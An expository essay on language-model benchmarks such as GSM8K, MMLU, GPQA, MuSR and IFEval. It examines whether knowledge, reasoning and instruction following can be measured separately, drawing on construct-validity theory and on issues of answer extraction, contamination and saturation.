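# Benchmarks of reasoning and instruction following in language models, and whether they measure separate abilities

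## Knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and what it means to separate them

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. The score is usually the percentage of responses that pass. Some benchmarks test knowledge, some test multi-step reasoning, and some test whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as "use no commas". Developers tend to publish the results side by side. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the Allen Institute for AI's models of that name, groups scores under headings that include Math, Reasoning, IF (for instruction following) and Knowledge & QA.

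Such headings do not necessarily name separate abilities, and researchers disagree about which test belongs under which heading. Ettinger and colleagues put MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, under knowledge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the tests that the field presents as reasoning benchmarks. Either choice is defensible, because a chemistry question may need a fact, a calculation and an answer in the requested form, and the score is a single percentage.

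### From a prompt to a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The model returns a passage of text but the key holds a number, so a program has to find the final answer in the response, a step called answer extraction. The program then normalises the answer so that "$18" and "18.0" count as the same.

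A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on how its final answers are extracted from its responses. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer all 1,319 GSM8K test problems once, then scored those same responses with three extractors. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. Taking the number after a marker that conventionally precedes the final answer gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases like "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Verma also varied the maximum response length, and the same model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

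On a multiple-choice test, the scorer can extract the letter from the model's written answer, or skip the writing and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Verma found that three reasonable set-ups, two using written answers and one using probabilities, gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth set-up read the letter probabilities at a position where the chat format did not reliably put the answer, and it gave 21.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The choice among reasonable set-ups therefore made little difference here, but a very low score is a reason to check the scorer before drawing conclusions about the model.

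### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How easily a model gets through this process depends on its training. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, which was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a convention on plant varieties and the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. It had learned the fact but had no particular tendency to give the answer and stop.

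Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to respond to requests. Lambert says this stage teaches formatting and lays the basis for instruction following. Training on human preferences usually comes next. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely.

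A reasoning model is one that has learned in training to write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its final answer. Nwadike and colleagues explain that writing these steps helps because one pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, while a hard problem may need much more than an easy one. The written steps hold partial results that later steps can use.

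Ettinger and colleagues built two kinds of model on the same pretrained base. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think writes out its thinking first. The names describe how each model responds rather than separate abilities, since the training data for Olmo 3 Think covered instruction following and general conversation as well as mathematics and code.

If a prompt limits the answer to three bullet points, the scorer must also decide whether bullet points in the chain of thought count. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) removes the thinking and passes only the final answer to the checker, which seems sensible. Token limits need care too. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a total limit of 256 tokens, the thinking used all of them, no final answer appeared, and accuracy was 8.4%.

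### One prompt and its demands

A language model might be given the prompt "A stone falls from rest from a height of 45 metres. Ignore air resistance and take g as 10 m/s². How fast is it moving when it reaches the ground? Answer in exactly three bullet points."

Knowledge means facts a model can supply that are not in the prompt. Here the model needs to know that a stone falling from rest covers a distance of ½gt² in time t and reaches a speed of gt. Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through several steps, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. Setting 45 equal to 5t² gives a time of 3 seconds, which then gives a speed of 30 m/s. Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks, such as giving the speed rather than the time and using 10 for g instead of 9.8. Format compliance is the part of instruction following that concerns the form of the output, in this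 case the three bullet points. The bullet count is also a verifiable constraint, meaning that a short program can check whether the response meets it.

A model can fail any one of these demands while meeting the others. If it misremembers the distance as gt², it will get about 21 m/s even with correct algebra. If it knows the formula but forgets to take a square root, it will get 9 seconds and 90 m/s. It can also reach the correct 30 m/s but break the formatting instruction by using four bullet points, or use three as instructed and still answer 90 m/s. A response of 29.7 m/s is harder to classify. Its physics is correct, but the model ignored an instruction by using 9.8 for g. A scorer with 30 in its answer key would record this as a failure of reasoning.

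The line between knowledge and reasoning is harder to draw than the line around format. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws it by how much the model must transform information to reach an answer. Retrieval requires little or no transformation, while reasoning requires operations such as inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. Wang and colleagues treat this as a continuum, since most tasks need some of both, and they label a benchmark by what most of its items require. The stone problem shows why the line is hard to draw, since a model that remembers the formula v² = 2gh can get to 30 m/s without working out the time, so the extra knowledge removes a step of reasoning.

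Nwadike and colleagues illustrate the two ends with real test items. One MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could hardly work it out. A question from LogiQA, a test of logical inference, describes a study in which a special programme for children aged 3 to 5 improved their later schooling, followed by a proposal to extend it to all children. To pick the option that exposes the flaw, the model must work out what the argument assumes and compare the options against it.

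Nwadike and colleagues use a stricter definition of reasoning than the one above. They define it as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. The stone problem may not count as reasoning by that standard, because it can be solved with a fixed procedure. They also note that the same problem may require reasoning from one model but not from another. A model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may complete the next one by following a familiar pattern. Because both models can give the same correct answer, they want evaluators to examine the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

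### Three tests of separation

One response can involve knowledge, reasoning and instruction following together. The claim that they are separate abilities can mean three things, each with its own test.

A prompt passes the scoring test if a scorer can grade two abilities separately on the same response. The stone prompt passes easily because one program can check the response for 30 m/s and another can count bullet points, and neither needs the other's result.

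The ranking test is whether benchmarks of the two abilities rank models differently. Ettinger and colleagues report a clear reversal. A 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 line of reasoning models scored 92.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 78.7 on IFEval, a benchmark of verifiable constraints. The older OLMo 2 32B Instruct scored 49.2 on MATH and 85.8 on IFEval. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 96.2 on MATH and 93.8 on IFEval, so the reversal does not show that a model must give up one ability to gain the other.

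The intervention test is to change the training or the prompt and see whether one score moves without the other moving in the same way. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* is a clean version of this test because it compares the same model on the same prompts with thinking switched on and off. The model's stored knowledge is the same in both conditions, so any difference in how well it follows constraints comes from the switch and from chance in text generation.

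Two abilities can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on reasoning and 30, 50 and 70 on compliance. The abilities pass the scoring test because the scorer has graded two different things, but they fail the ranking test because both sets of scores put the models in the same order. If further training then adds ten points to every model's compliance and nothing to its reasoning, the abilities pass the intervention test, even though the order of the models is still the same on both.

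Conversely, models may rank differently on two benchmarks because their developers chose different training data, even though a single change to a model can move both scores together. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) studies models whose reasoning mode the user can switch on or off. It finds that switching it on improves the recall of simple facts, on questions that need no chain of inference. Much of the gain came from the model first recalling related facts, which helped it recall the one it needed. Someone who assumed that the switch affects only reasoning would misinterpret the higher knowledge score.

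Another weakness of the ranking test is that the scoring method alone can reverse the order of two models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports such a reversal on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Gemma-4 scores 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scores 59.2% when the scorer compares option probabilities, but Gemma-4 drops to 45.7% and Qwen3.6 rises to 85.9% when the scorer uses written answers. I would therefore give little weight to a single reversal between two benchmarks that also differ in scoring method.

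### A hundred responses

To illustrate the scoring test, suppose a model answers 100 prompts like the one about the stone, and a scorer checks whether each response is correct and whether it follows the format.

| | Compliant | Non-compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

On the same hundred responses, the model scores 70 for reasoning, 50 for compliance and 40 when a scorer requires both. Someone who saw only the joint score could not tell that the model usually gets the physics right. Better formatting alone could raise the joint score to 70. The same confusion arises by accident if an extractor can read answers only from compliant responses. It will find 40 right answers, and the developers may publish that figure as a reasoning score.

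If right answers and compliance were independent within this set, the expected joint score would be 0.70 × 0.50 × 100, or 35. The actual score is 40. Of the right answers, 57% are compliant, compared with 33% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between the two grades is about 0.22. This correlation cannot be calculated from the separate scores, because totals of 70 and 50 are compatible with any joint score from 20, the smallest possible overlap, to 50, where every compliant response is also right.

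The extra five could come from the mix of prompts rather than from a shared ability. Suppose 50 of the prompts are short, and on these the model always keeps to the format and gets 40 right. The other 50 are long, and on these it never keeps to the format and gets 30 right. Together they give the table above. Yet within each group the format result never varies, so it cannot be related to whether the answer is right. The table also cannot be used for the ranking test, which needs several models, or for the intervention test, which needs results from before and after the intervention.

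### Construct validity and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as an attribute that researchers assume people have and that shows up in their test performance, such as anxiety or mathematical competence. No one can observe a construct directly, and no single outcome settles how much of it a person has. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. One of the paper's examples applies almost unchanged to language models. If students often misread the questions on a test of mathematical competence, a low score may reflect the misreading rather than weak mathematics.

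They also recognized that interventions can help validate a test. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, that supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the score, that counts against the test. They treated validity as a matter of degree. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores (0.40 squared) does not reflect creativity.

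Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies these ideas to language models, treating a capability as a construct and a benchmark score as an imperfect indicator of it. If MATH and FrontierMath, another mathematics benchmark, both measure mathematical skill, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. MATH scores should also correlate more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with scores on a history quiz. Otherwise, the scores are no evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from a general ability to do well on benchmarks. This second requirement is called discriminant validity, which is evidence that tests of different abilities give results that differ in the expected way.

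Kearns credits both requirements to Cronbach and Meehl, but the explicit procedure for checking them comes from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). The paper's classic example of failure is a test of "social intelligence" whose validity the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of the test's parts correlated less with one another (0.23 to 0.31) than each did with the part of a general mental alertness test that used a similar kind of task (0.31 to 0.48).

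Campbell and Fiske concluded that every test combines a trait with a method, and that a high correlation between two tests may come from a shared trait or a shared method. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure more than one trait by more than one method. Language model benchmarks have a similar problem. Scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks may correlate partly because both require the model to put its answer letter in the right place, and scores on a reasoning benchmark may correlate with scores on a formatting benchmark because the software that extracts the reasoning answers depends on the format of the response.

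Unlike people, models have a known size, and larger models do better at most things. Kearns warns that size can make unrelated scores rise together, and builds a statistical model to separate out the effect of size. Even so, a high correlation between two benchmarks does not prove that they measure one ability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that in the leading theory of human cognitive abilities, reasoning, memory and other capabilities are distinct but still expected to correlate. Whether language models share that structure is an open question. A correlation between a reasoning benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark therefore means little without a measure of how strongly two reasoning benchmarks correlate with each other.

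## What knowledge and reasoning benchmarks measure

How strongly scores on two reasoning benchmarks should correlate depends on what their questions require, and the label "reasoning" gives little guidance on that. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmark Comparability*, count 18 reasoning benchmarks from 2020 and 435 from 2025. They argue that scores under this label often come from tests with different tasks, conditions and criteria for success. Among seven well-known tests, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA lean towards knowledge, while GSM8K, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR are usually labelled reasoning benchmarks.

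| Benchmark | Test questions | What the scorer looks for | Score from pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | one letter out of four | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | one letter out of up to ten | about 11% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | one letter out of four | 25% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | a number | near 0 |
| MATH | 5,000 | an expression inside a box | near 0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks | an option or an exact string | at least 22% |
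| MuSR | 756 | one option | 25% to 50%, by type of story |

### The exam-style tests

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam. The original scorer uses the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters rather than a written answer.

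Many of the questions test facts, but some need hardly any. In one high-school mathematics question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. The units are invented, so the model has no facts about them to recall and has to convert 42 baps to 70 yaps, then 70 yaps to 40 daps. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that GPT-3 did not always apply rules it could state. It could spell out the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

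By 2024 the leading models scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the test as *MMLU-Pro* to require more reasoning. They ran eight small models on the old questions and discarded the 5,886 that more than four of them got right. This removed 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They then added college-level science problems, used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options, and had experts check the result. Models write a chain of thought before choosing an answer.

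Writing out the steps raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 1.5 on MMLU. It raised the score of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, by 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro and lowered it by 3.9 on MMLU. This is good evidence that working through a problem helps on MMLU-Pro. But Wang and colleagues changed the questions and the number of options at the same time, and choosing among ten plausible options may require some reasoning even when the underlying fact is simple.

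MMLU-Pro still depends heavily on knowledge. Experts who examined 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. Models with similar total scores can also have opposite strengths. InternMath-20B-Plus, a mathematics model, scored 37.1% overall, and Llama-2-70B, a general model, scored 37.5%. But InternMath scored 56.1% in mathematics and 20.5% in history, while Llama scored 26.8% and 45.9%. The scoring method cannot explain this difference, because both subjects use the same format and scorer. However, the difference between mathematics and history does not fully separate reasoning from knowledge, because mathematics also requires knowing facts.

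GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts scored 34% after more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access, and experts in the relevant field scored 65%. GPQA Diamond, the version that developers usually report, keeps the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

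This rule selects for whatever specialists have that clever outsiders with a browser lack. That could be knowledge of hard-to-find facts or the judgement to see which facts to combine, and the rule does not distinguish between the two. This may be why the classifications disagree. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* treats Diamond as a test of multi-step scientific reasoning, while Zhang and colleagues classify GPQA as knowledge reasoning.

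### The reasoning tests

GSM8K is the simplest of the four. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of human-written word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Only the final number is scored, so a solution with faulty working can pass. A 6-billion-parameter model still scored higher when trained to write full solutions (20.6%) than when trained to give only the answer (5.2%). Besides reasoning, the problems require careful reading, accurate calculation and knowledge of everyday facts, such as the number of days in a week.

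*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) uses harder problems from high-school competitions. In one, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must count the different pairs he could choose. There is one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. The model has to put its answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, and the scorer compares the contents with the key. The scorer accepts 0.5 for 1/2, but the key follows certain conventions, such as writing probabilities as simplified fractions. A MATH score therefore partly measures whether the model follows the required format. It also partly measures knowledge of theorems and standard techniques, which can shorten a problem considerably.

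BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 tasks selected from a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection rules. Some were practical, such as a minimum number of examples and an answer that a program can check. The main rule was that the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. The tasks were therefore chosen mainly because language models found them hard, rather than to fit a theory of reasoning. They include evaluating true-or-false expressions, detecting sarcasm, putting adjectives in the right order and recommending films. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) groups the film task with the sports and date tasks as ones that use world knowledge.

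Even a task that looks like pure logic may not test what its designers intended. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the task of evaluating true-or-false expressions harder by lengthening the expressions, but their reference model stayed accurate by rewriting each one as a line of Python and evaluating that.

*MuSR* deliberately requires commonsense knowledge. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) built its stories backwards from the solution. For a murder mystery, they began with one suspect's means, motive and opportunity. GPT-4 expanded each of these facts into supporting evidence, then wrote a story of about 1,000 words around that evidence, leaving out anything most people would know. Solving a typical mystery takes about ten steps of inference and nine unstated commonsense facts. In the other stories, the model must work out where a character would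 look for an object, or how to assign three people to two tasks.

MuSR scores also depend on how much of the method the prompt explains. When asked only to think step by step, GPT-4 solved 65.6% of the murder mysteries and 41.8% of the object stories. When the prompt also described how to decide, for example by checking means, motive and opportunity, it solved 80.4% of the mysteries and 60.9% of the object stories. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right procedure, and the higher scores partly reflect how well GPT-4 follows a procedure it is given.

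### Where recall ends and inference begins

One MMLU medical question describes a 33-year-old man with thyroid cancer. Surgeons remove his thyroid and tie off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck. Afterwards his blood calcium is 7.5 mg/dL, his albumin is 4 g/dL and his parathyroid hormone is 200 pg/mL. The model must identify which damaged vessel explains these results. The options are branches of the costocervical trunk, the external carotid artery and the thyrocervical trunk, and a tributary of the internal jugular vein.

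Answering this question mostly requires recall. A doctor knows that 7.5 is low for calcium, and that a normal albumin level means the low reading is genuine. The doctor also knows that the parathyroid glands control calcium, that they sit behind the thyroid, and that their blood comes mainly from the inferior thyroid artery, which branches off the thyrocervical trunk. From these facts, the doctor can infer that the calcium is low because the glands have lost their blood supply and are failing, so the damaged vessel is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk. Someone who has already learned that this operation can damage this artery only needs to identify the trunk it branches from.

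The question also requires the model to interpret the hormone level. A level of 200 is low by the older reference table of the US licensing exam, which gave a range of 230 to 630, but high by the ranges most laboratories use now. The exam's convention could therefore mislead a model with sound medical knowledge. A model could also answer correctly without medical knowledge, because "thyrocervical" is the only option that resembles "thyroid".

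In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The model has to multiply 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, recall that a dozen is 12, multiply to get 96 cookies, and divide by 16 to get 6 each. The size of a dozen is the only outside fact it needs, and each later step uses an earlier result. One model might take a dozen to be ten and answer 5, while another might misread the awkward original wording, "4, 2 dozen batches", as two dozen cookies in total. The benchmark would count either error as a failure of mathematical reasoning.

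### Sorting questions into recall and reasoning

*Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) tried to separate reasoning questions from knowledge questions across whole medical benchmarks. It took the expert labels in MedXpertQA and used a classifier to extend them to other medical tests. Only 32.8% of the questions were classified as mainly reasoning, so an overall medical score mostly measures recall rather than clinical reasoning. The figure is approximate because reasoning questions also tend to be much longer, and the classifier may partly be detecting length.

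In *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, models scored lower on reasoning questions than on those testing recall or understanding, by 5.12 points in one comparison. On multiple-choice questions with a single right answer, reasoning models outscored their ordinary counterparts by an average of 10.67 points on the reasoning items and 4.02 on the understanding items. The reasoning items' lower starting scores left more room to improve, which could explain part of this difference, but a starting gap of about five points would not normally make the gains more than twice as large. The division therefore seems to reflect a real difference between the questions, though not a sharp one, since scores on the understanding items improved too. That improvement fits the finding in *Thinking to Recall* that written thinking helps models retrieve facts.

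A more direct approach is to write questions that knowledge cannot help with. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) used a program to generate logical arguments, and wrote each one once in plain English and once with invented words, such as "All raths are uffish". Models had to identify which conclusions must follow. Ten models averaged 83.0% accuracy in English and 84.4% with the invented words, so on these questions, at least, reasoning scores hardly depended on knowledge of the world.

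The same study found divisions within reasoning. GPT-4o scored 86.3% at picking valid conclusions but 10.0% at constructing a counterexample that proves an argument invalid. The reasoning model o3 scored above 98% on both. Rabern and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical notation. Its translation accuracy rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, while its accuracy at picking valid conclusions went from 36.7% to 39.7%, a small change on 300 questions. If a model can be good at one reasoning skill and poor at a closely related one, a single reasoning score may hide as much as a score that mixes reasoning with recall.

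### Benchmark Profiling

All of these studies sort the questions. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) instead aimed to find the parts of a network that support a given ability, disable them, and see which benchmark scores fall.

The benchmark covers ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence: analogical, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning, commonsense and causal reasoning, recall of a passage in the prompt, long-term knowledge, and understanding of how the entities in a passage relate. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 four-option questions for each ability. Ten volunteers with degrees matched a sample of the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

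Kim and colleagues next estimated how much each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, matters for a set of questions. They briefly trained the model on the questions to measure how its error responds to a small change in each parameter. They then multiplied that response by the parameter's value and ignored the sign, which approximates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero. After restoring the original model, they set the top 1.024% of parameters to zero, considering only those in the feed-forward layers. These layers process each token's representation separately, whereas attention layers carry information between tokens. Disabling attention parameters as well destroyed the model's fluency and cut its GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to about 10%.

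Finally they ran the original and the disabled model on each benchmark and calculated the Ability Impact Score:

AIS = (original accuracy − disabled accuracy) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means that the model's accuracy fell to chance, 0 means that it did not change, and a negative score means that it rose. On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a fall from 75% to 70% gives 5/50, or 0.1.

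Kim and colleagues profiled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on ten benchmarks. Six were multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA, LogiQA and a logical deduction task from BIG-Bench. The others were GSM8K, the factual test NQ-Open, and the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP. The Llama results often do not match the names of the tests:

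| Benchmark | Abilities with the highest AIS | Ability the name suggests |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | long-term knowledge 0.091, relations between entities 0.087 | quantitative reasoning 0.060 |
| LogiQA | temporal 0.033, commonsense 0.033 | deductive reasoning 0.019 |
| BIG-Bench logical deduction | quantitative 0.069, deductive 0.068 | deductive reasoning 0.068 |
| CommonsenseQA | inductive 0.064, spatial 0.056 | commonsense reasoning 0.026 |
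| NQ-Open | spatial 0.094, temporal 0.094 | long-term knowledge 0.086 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that tests with similar labels can draw on different ones. The coding tests had some of the highest scores and the broadest profiles. On LogiQA and WinoGrande, disabling certain abilities slightly raised accuracy, which they attribute to irrelevant knowledge misleading the model. However, the negative scores are all between 0 and −0.01, which by the formula means an accuracy gain of less than one point, so chance could explain them.

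The conclusion that benchmarks mix abilities is plausible, but I doubt that the method isolates the abilities. NQ-Open consists of short factual questions, yet disabling the parameters for spatial reasoning lowered its score more than disabling those for long-term knowledge. It is hard to believe that factual recall needs spatial reasoning, so the parameters chosen for spatial reasoning probably serve other abilities too. All ten question sets came from the same model in the same four-option format, so the method may partly select parameters that handle multiple-choice questions in general, which is the shared-method problem that Campbell and Fiske described. A good check would be to disable an equal number of parameters, chosen at random or for their importance to ordinary text, and subtract the resulting drop in score from the original drop.

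Some of the published scores also do not match the formula. After Kim and colleagues disabled the parameters for recalling a passage, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 73.5% on GSM8K and from 17.9% to 12.0% on NQ-Open. The formula gives scores of 0.049 and 0.33 for these drops, but the paper lists 0.072 and 0.088. This makes comparisons between benchmarks unreliable, although the ranking of abilities within one benchmark may still be correct.

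The agreement between models is also weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.64 between the models' profiles and treat anything above 0.5 as broadly consistent. Under the formula they give, two lists of ten random numbers would typically score above 0.8.

### Guesses, shortcuts and memorised answers

A high score may also come from something other than the intended ability, such as guessing. If a model can work out half of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, it scores on average 50% plus a quarter of the other 50%, or 62.5%. With ten options, it would score 55%. On the four-option test, the model would score higher if it could rule out two options on each question it guesses, because each guess would then have an even chance of being right.

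Shortcuts are harder to spot because they depend on the particular questions. In the BBH task of naming a shape from drawing instructions, Kazemi and colleagues found that instructions with three line commands always described a triangle, so a model could get those items right without picturing the shape. Sprague and colleagues checked MuSR for shortcuts with two crude rules. Accusing the suspect with the longest chapter solved 50.0% of the murder mysteries, the same as chance. Choosing the most frequently mentioned place solved 35.9% of the object stories. They call this near chance, but it is 11.3 percentage points above the 24.6% expected from guessing.

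Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. It is a serious possibility for MMLU, whose questions came from free websites, and for MATH, many of whose problems are on a public competition site. If a model has memorised 30% of a test and can solve 60% of the rest, it will score 72%. Only a fresh set of equally hard questions would show the true 60%. Sprague and colleagues used a program to generate MuSR's stories, partly so that they could replace any that leaked.

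Experts working on MMLU-Pro found 350 wrong answer keys among the roughly 8,000 MMLU questions left after the first filter. A model that reasons correctly should lose marks on those questions, so a near-perfect score on the uncorrected versions would be further evidence of memorisation.

Training on similar problems can also raise a model's benchmark score. In *TinyGSM* (2023), GPT-3.5 wrote problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in Python. Training on them raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on the real test from 44.6% to 68.2%, and using a second model to select among its candidate solutions raised the score to 81.5%. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that a model would need about 10 quadrillion parameters to reach 80% through size alone. The small model's score is poor evidence that it can reason about other kinds of problem, even though it had not simply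 memorised the test.

Deveci and Ataman (2025) observe in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* that it is generally unknown whether better models or contamination contributed more to the rise in scores. Scores often drop when a new benchmark arrives, but new benchmarks are usually harder as well as less familiar, so the drop does not show how much contamination had raised earlier scores.

### Which tests still distinguish the leading models

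A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. Deveci and Ataman collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by August 2025 on 52 benchmarks. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Only two of the other 25 dated from before 2023, and both were video tests. Their 80% threshold is low, since a test can still separate a model at 82% from one at 94%, but the results show how quickly the older tests became easy.

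GSM8K, MATH and BBH no longer distinguish the leading models of late 2026. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, passed 90% on GSM8K in Verma's tests, and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B passed 90% on MATH. Scores on BBH had reached the same level by early 2025, and Kazemi and colleagues noted that developers had stopped reporting them. MMLU had already stopped separating the best models in 2024, so researchers built MMLU-Pro.

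The published case for MMLU-Pro and MuSR relies on results from older models. GPT-4o led MMLU-Pro with 72.6% in 2024, and GPT-4 trailed the human majority vote on MuSR by 14 to 34 points in 2023. These results give no reason to expect similar gaps among current models.

Harder replacements do not necessarily last. Kazemi and colleagues replaced every BBH task with a more difficult one, and in early 2025 the best reasoning model averaged only 44.8%. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a top score of about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 its maintainer, Epoch AI, declared it saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

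Of the seven benchmarks, GPQA Diamond has the best claim to still tell top models apart. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* described it as a meaningful way to do so as recently as May 2026. But it has only 198 questions, so a model whose true accuracy is 90% will usually score between about 86% and 94%, and a lead of two or three points between top models could easily be luck.

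## What tests of explicit constraints measure

On GPQA, MATH and the other benchmarks above, a model earns credit for a right answer but can lose it by giving that answer in the wrong form. A second group of benchmarks grades only whether a response meets explicit constraints. The best known is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They used verifiable constraints, such as "write 450 to 500 words", to avoid relying on human graders, who are slow and expensive, or on a model as grader, which can be wrong. They excluded instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard is unclear.

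### How IFEval works

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. Some types require or forbid certain keywords. Others set the number of words, sentences, paragraphs or bullet points. The rest cover features such as language, letter case, punctuation, and how the response begins and ends. Most types have settings that vary between prompts, so one prompt may require at least 400 words and another fewer than 487.

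Zhou and colleagues wrote the prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple tasks. These constraints can conflict, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They also had a model reword the rest, because otherwise a high score might only show that the tested model was good with one particular phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

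Each type of constraint has its own program, which checks the response against the constraint's settings and returns a pass or a fail. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reprints the program for bullet points, which counts the lines that begin with an asterisk or a hyphen and compares the total with the required number. It therefore doesn't count bullet points written with the "•" symbol, but does count a dividing line made of three hyphens.

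In one IFEval prompt, the model must identify who built the first artificial ice rink, include the keys Name, Location and Year, and use fewer than 487 words. Zhou and colleagues print the response "(1) Name: John Gamgee (2) Location: London, England (3) Year: 1876". The program checks only the word count, so this response passes with 11 words. Any other response under 487 words would also pass, even if it were false, left out the year or had nothing to do with the question.

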